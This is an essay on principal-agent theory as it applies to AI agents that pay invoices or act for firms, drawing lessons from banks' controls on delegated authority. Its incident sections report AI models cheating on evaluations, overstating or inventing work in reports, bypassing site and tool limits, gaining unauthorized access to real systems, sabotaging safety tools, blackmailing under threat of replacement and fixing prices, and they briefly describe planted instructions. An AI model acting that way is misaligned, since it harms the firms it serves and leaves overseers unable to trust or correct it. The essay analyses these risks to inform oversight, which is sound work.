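# Principal-agent problems with AI agents that act for firms, and what banks' controls on delegated authority suggest for overseeing them

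## Delegation and what it costs

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, that cannot watch everything the agent does. Economists have studied the problem since around 1970, mostly between shareholders and managers, employers and employees, or insurers and their customers. Firms now also face it with AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a payment system. A firm that lets one pay its bills has appointed an agent in the economic sense too, because economists use the word for anyone or anything that acts for a principal, including software.

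A manufacturer might use an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, then pays it or holds it back. The finance director sees the monthly totals, but not whether the agent skipped checking a given invoice against the delivery note. Similarly, a bank might let a branch manager lend to local businesses. Head office sees the loans on its books, and in a year or two it will see which ones have gone bad. It does not see how carefully the manager examined a borrower's accounts, or whether the borrower is the manager's cousin. Both principals have granted delegated authority, a written power to commit the firm up to a stated amount and for stated purposes.

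Both arrangements are ordinary. In 1973, the economist Stephen Ross called agency "one of the oldest and commonest codified modes of social interaction". He counted the relationship between employer and employee, and even that between the state and the people it governs, as partly one of agency.

### What the principal cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two kinds. In the first, hidden action, the agent does something after the delegation that the principal cannot observe. The usual example is effort. A patient cannot check whether a doctor is being as diligent as possible, and a landlord cannot watch a tenant farmer all season. The outcome must also depend partly on chance, or the principal could infer the agent's conduct from it. A bad harvest may be due to a lazy tenant or a dry summer, and a wrong payment may be due to a careless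 check or a well-forged invoice.

The second kind is hidden information, where the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not. The principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. For example, head office knows that the branch manager approved a loan but not what the manager knew about the borrower. Some of that knowledge is hard information, such as audited accounts, which can go into a file for others to verify. The rest is soft information, which depends on the manager's judgement of the borrower's character and prospects.

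Economists also call hidden action moral hazard and hidden information adverse selection, though Arrow thought these insurance terms fitted only special cases. Closer monitoring helps with hidden action but does much less for hidden information, where the principal has to get the facts from someone else or draw them out of the agent, which costs money. In Arrow's example, a utility that cannot tell its heavy users from its light ones can offer two tariffs and let customers choose. Heavy users will choose the tariff meant for them only if it leaves them at least as well off as the other would, so the utility gives up some profit to learn which customers are heavy users.

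### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

The standard account of what all this costs comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define agency cost as the sum of three things:

- Monitoring cost is what the principal spends on watching, checking and restricting the agent. The definition is wider than the word suggests. Jensen and Meckling include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, so a cap on the size of payment an AI agent may make counts as monitoring just as much as a person reading its logs.
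- Bonding cost is what the agent, or someone standing behind it, puts at stake as a guarantee of good conduct. A manager who agrees to an outside audit, or takes out a bond against his own wrongdoing, is bonding.
- Residual loss is what remains after both. The agent still makes some decisions that the principal would have made differently, and the difference has a value in dollars.

Jensen and Meckling use the example of an owner who runs a firm and sells part of it. While he owns everything, a dollar of the firm's money spent on thicker carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on carpets, and this spending rises as he sells more shares. Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares, so the seller bears the loss. Jensen and Meckling add that carpets are probably the lesser problem. A manager with a small stake has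 less reason to look for new business, and the ventures he never tries don't appear in the firm's accounts.

An invented example illustrates the three parts with numbers. The manufacturer's AI agent pays 10,000 invoices a month, 9,000 for $500 and 1,000 for $15,500, for a total of $20 million. It pays 0.5% of the invoices of each size wrongly, and the firm never recovers a wrong payment. In an average month, the firm loses $22,500 on 45 small invoices and $77,500 on five large ones, or $100,000 in total. A person can review an invoice before payment for $6, and review catches 80% of errors. Nobody has posted a bond, so the bonding cost is zero.

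| Arrangement | Monitoring | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One review of every invoice | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Two reviews of every invoice | $120,000 | $4,000 | $124,000 |

One review costs $60,000 and saves $80,000 by catching bad payments. A second review costs the same and catches the same share of what the first one missed, but it saves only $16,000. A firm that does both reduces its losses from bad payments to almost nothing, but it spends $120,000 to save $96,000, which leaves it $24,000 worse off than if it had never reviewed at all.

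Jensen and Meckling model the loss from delegation as F(M), where M is spending on monitoring, and assume that F falls as M rises, but more and more slowly. The firm's value is then its ideal value minus both F(M) and M. This value peaks where the last dollar of monitoring reduces the loss by exactly one dollar. In most realistic cases F is still above zero at that point, so a firm that stops there deliberately accepts some loss.

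The size of the residual loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a firm manages delegation. Suppose the vendor improves the invoice agent so that it pays only 0.3% of invoices wrongly. Without review, the firm now loses $60,000 a month to wrong payments. Reviewing every invoice would still cost $60,000 a month but would save only $48,000, so between those two options the firm should drop the review. Its monthly residual loss then rises from $20,000 to $60,000, while its total cost falls from $80,000 to $60,000. An auditor who looked only at wrong payments would report that the firm was doing worse. With these figures, reviewing everything costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below 0.375%.

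Jensen and Meckling object to calling an agency cost waste merely because it is positive. Iron ore is scarce and costs money, they point out, and nobody calls the world inefficient for that. The fair comparison is with another arrangement that the firm could actually adopt. Their defence assumes that the person who sets up the delegation also bears its costs and so has every reason to keep them down. That holds for a manufacturer paying its own bills, but less well when the losses fall on someone else.

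Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, carry the three-part division over to AI agents, and argue that residual loss remains even when the agent has no interests of its own. They also write down a trade-off between review and harm. Let s be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is

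T(s) = c(1 − s) + h·s·(1 + βs)

where β measures how far unreviewed errors breed further errors. They imagine a purchasing agent that reads a planted instruction on a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review; that is a high β. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h is above c, and otherwise review nothing. If β is positive and h is below c, the cheapest share can lie in between. With β at 1.5, it is about 78% when the harm is three-tenths of the review cost, and about 8% when the harm is four-fifths of it.

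In the invoice example, h averages $10 and c is $6, so the formula recommends reviewing everything. That result assumes that review is perfect and averages over invoices of very different sizes. Darapaneni and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual model and state that nobody has estimated its parameters for a working agent. The general form of the trade-off is believable, but the percentages depend on the accuracy of the numbers a firm can supply, and few firms will know their β.

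### Which signals are worth using

Monitoring means collecting signals: logs, complaints, spot checks, exception reports. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which of them are worth anything. In his model a principal pays an agent according to a result x, such as profit, which depends partly on the agent's action a and partly on luck. The principal cannot see a. Suppose some further signal y is available. Holmstrom's condition for y to be useless is

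f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Here f is the probability of seeing that result together with that signal, given what the agent did. The equation holds when f is the product of g, which does not depend on the agent's action, and h, which does not depend on the signal. In that case the result alone provides as much information about the action as the result and the signal y together, so y has no value in a contract. In every other case y is informative, and Holmstrom proves that some contract using it leaves both principal and agent strictly better off, however noisy y is.

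The manufacturer learns nothing new from a second copy of the bank statement, so the copy fails the test. A log of whether the AI agent opened the purchase order before paying passes, even if it has gaps, because the bank statement doesn't show that.

Information about luck is also useful in setting pay. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman earns more the longer a machine runs, but the machine can also break down because of a part he has no control over. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more, for the same running time, when he could not have prevented the failure. Without that information, the owner has to pay more for the same effort, because the repairman bears risks unrelated to his work.

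Holmstrom sets out several of the theorem's limits. It assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it doesn't measure how much a signal is worth. The second review in the table above is informative but not worth its cost. To spend less, Holmstrom suggests, a principal can investigate only when the result is bad enough, or check at random. Both methods remain informative, and random checks work especially well when each check is precise. In the extreme case of a perfect check and a very heavy penalty, even a tiny chance of inspection keeps the agent honest, provided the agent minds the penalty.

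The value of monitoring also depends on the agent disliking risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent that is indifferent to risk, because such an agent can take on the whole result, good or bad, and then has every reason to be careful. An AI agent earns no wage and bears no losses, so neither the risk-averse nor the risk-neutral version describes it. A firm can still use Holmstrom's test, because someone deciding whether to correct an AI agent, restrict it or switch it off needs to know which records add information about its conduct beyond what the outcome shows.

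Real contracts leave out much of the information they could use. When the price of oil rises, nearly every oil company does well, yet many chief executives collect bonuses that aren't adjusted for it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* reports one explanation from the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, that firms with scattered shareholders are often badly governed. Arrow had a more forgiving explanation, that people settle for simple contracts because those with many conditions are costly to write, to understand and to verify when they are applied.

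### What the instructions leave out

Arrow also noticed that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Hart (2017), in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, builds a theory around that gap. Earlier models assumed complete contracts, which provide for everything that could happen. Actual contracts, Hart writes, "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman began to ask who has the right to decide about what a contract leaves out. They called this the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding that right over it.

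Hart gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal but cannot list every impurity it might contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it, so the mine's owner can charge a great deal to switch to cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, they could order the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager would then be an employee who needs permission for every improvement, and so would have less reason to think of any.

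According to VoxEU, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two other Nobel laureates, led Hart to drop residual control rights from nearly all his recent work. Roughly, they argued that parties who can foresee what a deal might be worth to them can write a contract that works around events they cannot describe. This is a serious objection to Hart's explanation of why firms own things, but a much weaker one to the observation that written instructions are incomplete.

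An AI agent's instructions don't settle every case. Suppose a manufacturer authorizes its agent in writing to pay any invoice that comes from an approved supplier and matches a purchase order. An approved supplier, which another company has just bought, then sends a matching invoice with new bank details. Read literally, the instruction covers this invoice, but whoever wrote it did not have such a case in mind. An experienced clerk would phone to check. If the firm has not assigned anyone to decide such cases, the agent decides them by whatever it does next. It then holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide what the instructions leave open, though no one meant to grant it.

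Longer instructions help up to a point, after which they bring the costs Arrow described. The alternative is a rule for everything the instructions do not cover, such as holding the payment and asking a named person. The drawback is much like the one in Hart's coal mine, because each invoice held for a question takes up time that delegating was meant to save.

### Why banks are worth studying

Jensen and Meckling open their paper with a passage from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) on the directors of joint-stock companies. Smith wrote that directors, as managers "rather of other people's money than of their own", could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over theirs, and that "negligence and profusion" would follow. Elsewhere in the book he made an exception for banking, one of the few trades he thought such companies could run well, because bankers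 could reduce its practice to strict rules.

Banks needed the rules more than most firms did. A branch manager lends money that belongs to depositors and shareholders, so Jensen and Meckling's condition that whoever delegates also bears the cost holds only in part. The manager works at a distance from head office, which learns about most decisions from paperwork. The transactions are also hard to undo, because a bank that has paid out money has to persuade someone to return it. An AI agent that pays invoices shares all three features. It spends money that is not its own, usually with nobody watching, and a payment to the wrong account may be gone within minutes.

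Over centuries banks have developed a set of controls on delegated authority. They cap what each officer may commit, and they divide transactions so that no one person or system can start, approve and record one alone (segregation of duties). They also inspect the books, move staff between posts, send them on compulsory leave, ask for bonds, and withdraw authority when they have doubts. Some of these controls have failed spectacularly, and the failures show where a control stopped working and what it had depended on. Most depended on some fact about people, such as that they tire, can be tempted or fear dismissal, whereas AI agents go wrong for other reasons.

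## How an AI agent's conduct can depart from what the firm wants

An AI agent's conduct, for example in paying invoices, can depart from what the firm wants for at least five reasons. Nobody can write the firm's objective out in full. The firm doesn't see all the information the agent works from. Training may have left the agent with aims that nobody chose, outsiders can plant instructions in the material it reads, and it may answer to several parties at once. Economists usually trace a bad delegation to the agent's own interests, as when a branch manager gains by lending to his cousin, but these five problems can arise without a personal tie of that kind. They also occur with human staff, though rarely in the same form.

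### An objective nobody can write out in full

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine that acts too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the warning as an early statement of what computer scientists call the alignment problem, and argues that economists have long studied the same problem under the name of agency. Much of the harm comes from what the stated objective omits, because an AI system that optimizes hard for that objective will often push whatever was left out to an extreme. An agent told to make an online shop profitable may do so through shady practices, because decency is harder to measure than profit.

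Suppose the manufacturer judges its invoice agent by the share of invoices it pays within ten days. Holding back an invoice to ask about new bank details lowers the score, so an agent tuned to that score will ask less often. A clerk paid a bonus for speed would also ask less often. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a firm can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, and a flat wage can work better.

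When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model gamed its objective by cheating on some tasks. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR adds that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A firm that judged this model by the number of tasks it marked complete would be counting cheating as success, as the 270-hour estimate does.

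Human workers also get incomplete instructions, and mostly cope. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) uses the theory of incomplete contracts, which Hart helped to develop, to explain why. In its example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, but the reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the worker walks around the vase because law, custom and common sense supply the unwritten terms. The paper concludes that AI systems would need some way to draw on the same sources.

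Today's language models have learned many unwritten rules from text, but they fill gaps in their instructions unevenly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip to the police, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A temporary worker would not need a written rule to know not to invent evidence in a murder inquiry. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as the model producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

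Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9, along with other unintended actions on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop just before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described the consequences as "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for stray web forms, but an invoice agent that made the same mistake would have sent the money.

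### Inputs and reasoning the firm never sees

A principal who delegates a task to an AI agent cannot see everything that drives the agent's decisions. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, identify two hidden influences: the agent's context window and its parameters. The context window is the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, and the principal has usually not read it. The parameters are numbers set by training, and even someone with access to them cannot work out a decision by reading them. The agent's explanation does not solve this problem, because the agent typically writes it after the decision, and the principal may see little or none of the reasoning that came before.

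The human counterpart is the branch manager's soft information about a borrower, some of it gathered over lunches that head office could never fully record. Software has one advantage here, because the firm can record every document an AI agent opens, but somebody still has to read the records. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study that gave AI agents six days for each of two research projects. The investigators spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs and found that the agents had ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

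Kolt raises a legal aspect of the problem. Under the common law, an agent must tell the principal any facts it knows that the principal would want to know. But nobody has a settled way to establish what an AI agent knows.

Most of the time, the firm instead reads the agent's own account of its work, and the evidence suggests that these accounts are unreliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

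Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a larger test, with nine AI systems and 15 open scientific problems. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of research integrity, in most cases because they described work that the system had not done. Some contained figures that contradicted the system's own logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the task without saying so. The exact count deserves some caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine systems tested and had the best result, with 11 papers that passed. Human scientists also agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. If it was too lenient with its own papers, the true number of failures would be higher.

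These were research tasks, and a report on an invoice is much simpler. But suppose the invoice agent writes "checked against delivery note" 10,000 times a month. A clerk who writes that without looking is lying and knows the possible consequences, but the agent may write it because such reports usually include it. If the line appears whether or not the check took place, the firm learns nothing from it, and it fails Holmstrom's test for a useful signal.

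### Aims acquired in training

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, in part by rewarding outputs that score well, and the scoring is imperfect. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish reward misspecification, where designers give the system an incomplete objective, from reward hacking, where the system exploits a loophole in the objective it has. A habit that was rewarded in training can then persist when a customer uses the model in its accounts department, much as a salesman trained by a crooked manager can bring bad habits to a new firm. In economic terms this is hidden information, because the agent's type was fixed before the firm appointed it.

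Sometimes the acquired habits look like an agenda. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that one of Anthropic's experimental models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic has also found models altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human colleague, in some cases against the user's instructions. Researchers built these situations to bring out bad conduct, so they show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often a firm would encounter it.

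Four incidents outside the laboratory better illustrate such aims in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no further case as severe.

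Anthropic examined three of the incidents by rerunning the models from points partway through, changing the evidence given to them, and checking whether their actions changed.

| Model | What it made of the evidence | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real | Carried on when the signs became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous |
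| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica | Stopped in the original run when it realized its mistake, but carried on in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it | Went ahead much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack |

Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. The nearest human counterpart is a loan officer who needs one more deal to meet his quota and decides that the borrower's accounts look fine. Although he isn't stealing, the bank may lose as much money as it would from theft.

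The assessment also corrected one from July, in which Anthropic reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

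The setting was unusual because the models were ordered to attack something, ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, and were given instructions that were false on the main point. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, but it was judging its own models, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. A firm's invoice agent will never be told to break into anything, but it will meet obstacles to finishing its tasks every day.

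### Instructions planted by outsiders

An AI agent receives its instructions as text, just as it receives invoices, emails and web pages. Someone who wants to misdirect the agent can put a command in one of those documents and hope that the agent obeys it as if it were one of its instructions. Darapaneni and colleagues' purchasing agent places its forty overpriced orders after obeying such a command.

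Staff fall for forged instructions too. A clerk might wire money after getting an urgent email that seems to come from the chief executive. Neither the clerk nor the AI agent is disloyal, so a control aimed at disloyalty would miss both. But the clerk would probably be puzzled by an invoice with orders addressed to her in the small print, whereas an AI agent might follow them.

Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues argue that in current AI systems, safety training and the system's standing instructions set the edges of this zone, and the model complies with whatever falls inside. When agents pass work along a chain, each may hand on a bad instruction without examining it. Tomašev and colleagues would like agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but looks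 odd in context, though this would hold up some of the firm's invoices.

An agent's persistence can make it easier to attack. According to Search Engine Journal, several Claude models got around a limit on their own web tools because it was hindering their tasks. Anthropic had set the limit partly to block planted instructions.

### Several principals at once

Economic models usually give an agent one principal, but an AI agent in a firm has more parties around it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) names two others: the delegator, who gives the agent a particular task, and the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. At the manufacturer, the firm is the principal, an accounts clerk may be the delegator, and a software vendor runs the agent. The developer that trained the underlying model is a further party, and it decided what the model would refuse to do for anyone.

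The firm, the clerk using the agent and the vendor supplying it can want different things. The clerk may want a friendly supplier paid early, against the firm's policy. The vendor may charge by use and so gain from every extra step the agent takes. Kolt observes that private companies build the most advanced agents for profit, and concludes that these agents do not by default show their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. Insurance brokers and estate agents face similar conflicts, which the common law addresses through a duty of loyalty. This duty forbids an agent to take a private benefit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for other ends. Kolt writes that translating the duty into software is on some level a restatement of the alignment problem.

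An agent may also serve someone other than its principal, such as a customer. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to agree to users' requests.

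Later models ran the shop better than the early one, which had given away its principal's money. But Anthropic reports that in another business test, the more recent Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices to make more money, although price fixing is illegal and the model had earlier described it as unethical.

### What an AI agent lacks, and what it adds

Most remedies for agency problems work through something the agent wants. Rauba and colleagues give the textbook case of a mine owner who cannot see whether a miner works hard. A good month yields $2,000 in gold and a bad one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good month from one-third to two-thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for a good month, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to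 make up for the effort, he works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The same offer would have no effect on an AI agent, because it has no use for $100. It also has no career to protect, and nobody can sue it because it is not a legal person. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver on why developers' attempts to build in a concern for money would backfire. A program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem that agency law exists to solve.

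In some of Anthropic's simulated offices, models that faced replacement resorted to blackmail, which looks like a harmful response to fear of dismissal. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now attributes this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, that is good news, but it leaves the firm with an agent that does not mind being switched off and therefore does not work more carefully to avoid it.

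An AI agent also brings risks that no employee does. One is that it can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose that 200 of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices come in an unusual layout, 180 of them for $500 and 20 for $15,500. If ten clerks share the work evenly and one of them misreads the account number on that layout, the firm can expect to send about $40,000 a month to the wrong place. If the AI agent misreads it, all 200 payments go to the wrong place, for a total of $400,000, or four times the agent's usual monthly loss. Running ten copies of the agent would not help, because all ten would misread the number.

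Speed makes this worse, because an agent could pay all 200 in a few minutes, before the first supplier rings to ask where the money is. Kolt expects speed and scale to make AI agents costly to monitor, and quotes three other legal scholars on the circularity of asking people to check systems designed to outperform them.

An agent's conduct can also change overnight. When a vendor moves to a new version of the model, the firm in effect has a different agent with the same login and authority. The two versions can behave very differently. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Conduct improved in this case, but another update could make it worse. Either way, the firm's records of the old version no longer describe the agent it has.

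### Whether the theory fits

People have argued since at least 2019 about whether agency theory applies to AI. That year the economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, responded to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems they cannot properly check, until they lose control. Hanson called this a prediction of extreme agency failure, and argued that economists' work on agency gives no reason to expect failures to become extreme just because agents are cleverer than their principals. People routinely hire lawyers and doctors who know more than they do.

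Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found that it neither supports Christiano's story nor counts against it. Economists' models rarely include an agent that can do things its principal has never thought of. The models also assume that someone will enforce the contract, and small changes in their assumptions can reverse their results. Carlier and Davidson thought the theory might still help estimate how much value AI agents would divert from their principals.

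Their dispute was about catastrophe, but one of the objections also applies to an accounts department. Holmstrom's model assumes that the principal knows what the agent might do, but not what it did. But whoever wrote the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 had not anticipated a tip to the homicide squad.

By 2026 the argument had moved to AI agents already at work. Kolt finds that principal-agent problems carry over to them better than the solutions do. An AI agent knows things its principal doesn't, has to interpret vague authority, may not be loyal, and can appoint subagents, all of which are problems lawyers will recognize. But the standard remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties depend on the agent being human. Kolt argues that they also address motivation, when an AI agent's problem is often competence. Kolt concedes in a note that writers on management have seen honest incompetence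 in people too.

In the September incidents, the models pursued the assigned task too hard and disregarded reasons to stop. They were highly competent and, as far as Anthropic could tell, were not pursuing goals of their own. A firm that screens its agent for ability and hidden goals could still miss this problem.

Rauba and colleagues are more confident that the principal-agent framework fits AI agents. They argue that a system of AI agents is a principal-agent problem if information is unequal and goals conflict, and they take laboratory evidence of scheming, the covert pursuit of an agent's own aims, to show that goals do conflict. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that goals conflict for now. They write that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", although they acknowledge the same laboratory evidence in a footnote and expect this to change once agents act for many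 different parties. The incidents on real systems so far support Tomašev and colleagues. But a firm has reason to worry whether or not goals conflict, because an honest agent that misreads an account number can lose the firm as much money as a dishonest one. Rauba and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they hold that unequal information does no harm if agents report truthfully and share the principal's goals.

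Their own notation helps to show which parts of the theory survive. They write an agent's payoff as

v = u(x, θ) + m

where x is the outcome, θ is the agent's private type, and m is a payment or penalty. The principal can influence the agent in two ways. It can restrict which outcomes x are possible, or it can use m to make some of them more attractive. For the miner, m does the work. For an invoice agent, the firm can set m to any figure it likes and nothing happens. The reward in training plays a similar part, but the developer controls that, and training is over before the firm signs up. The firm is left mainly with x, meaning what the agent is able to do at all, and with its own watchfulness. Banks have relied on both for a long time, alongside pay and the threat of dismissal.

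### How delegation changes the principal

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal's wishes stay the same when software takes over from a person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) tested whether they do in 13 studies. In many of them, participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn more for a higher one, so they are tempted to lie. In some versions they report the number themselves, and in others they instruct a machine to report it.

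About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give the machine an explicit rule, such as what to report for each number. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they set the machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them favour profit without spelling out a lie.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask the language models to cheat more often than they asked the human agents, but the models complied more often. They carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 60 to 95% of the time, compared with roughly 25 to 40% for human agents. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

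The sums were small, the participants had no employer, and the models are now old, so the percentages may not hold in a finance department. The pattern is still a concern there, because the person who sets up an AI agent is normally an employee, and so also an agent of the firm. An accounts manager who wants to make the quarter's cash figures look better could order a clerk to pay small suppliers late, but the clerk might refuse or tell someone. If the manager instead tells an AI agent to "improve the cash position", it may pay those suppliers late without comment, even though the manager never ordered it to.

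## Deciding which decisions to hand over

When a firm delegates a decision, it usually gains information and gives up some control. A branch manager knows the local borrowers better than head office, but may want to make different loans. An AI agent can read every invoice, purchase order and delivery note, which no finance director has time to do, but it may act on them in ways the firm would not choose. Economists have worked out when delegating to people is worth the loss of control, and reorganisations at several banks have tested parts of the theory.

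### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the boss does better to approve the proposal than to guess at an alternative.

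In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project, such as a loan. The principal finds out what each possible project would yield with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder. An informed principal picks the project it likes best, worth B. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves the agent's favourite, which is worth αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how closely their interests match. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The principal's expected payoff is

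u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of its own effort. The agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)·b, where b is the agent's private gain from its favourite project. The more often the principal is informed, the less often the agent gets its way, and the less reason it has to find anything out.

Suppose that the best loan is worth $100,000 to a bank, the manager's favourite is worth $80,000 on average, and the manager does less work the more head office checks, so that e = 1 − E. If head office never looks into the loans, the manager always does the work and the bank earns $80,000. If head office looks into them a quarter of the time, the bank earns $100,000 in those cases. In the other cases the manager has done the work only three times out of four, so the bank averages $60,000. Overall the bank averages $70,000, which is $10,000 less than with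 no checking, even if the checks cost nothing.

A principal can therefore gain by limiting its own ability to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss should take on more subordinates than seems sensible, because the subordinates know that an overloaded boss cannot interfere much. They add that promising to play golf instead would not work, because the boss could break the promise.

This result holds only when nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with tax evasion and embezzlement, where both sides know what misconduct looks like and more checking improves behaviour. Paying invoices is more like those cases, since the firm can usually say what a wrong payment is, while approving credit is more like the search for a good project.

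The model also suggests that a principal should hand over decisions that matter little to it and a lot to the agent, where it can trust the agent and lacks long experience of its own. Aghion and Tirole think this fits what companies do. Division managers often decide on purchasing and manufacturing, while head office keeps control of advertising and union negotiations, which affect the rest of the firm.

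### Asking for advice instead

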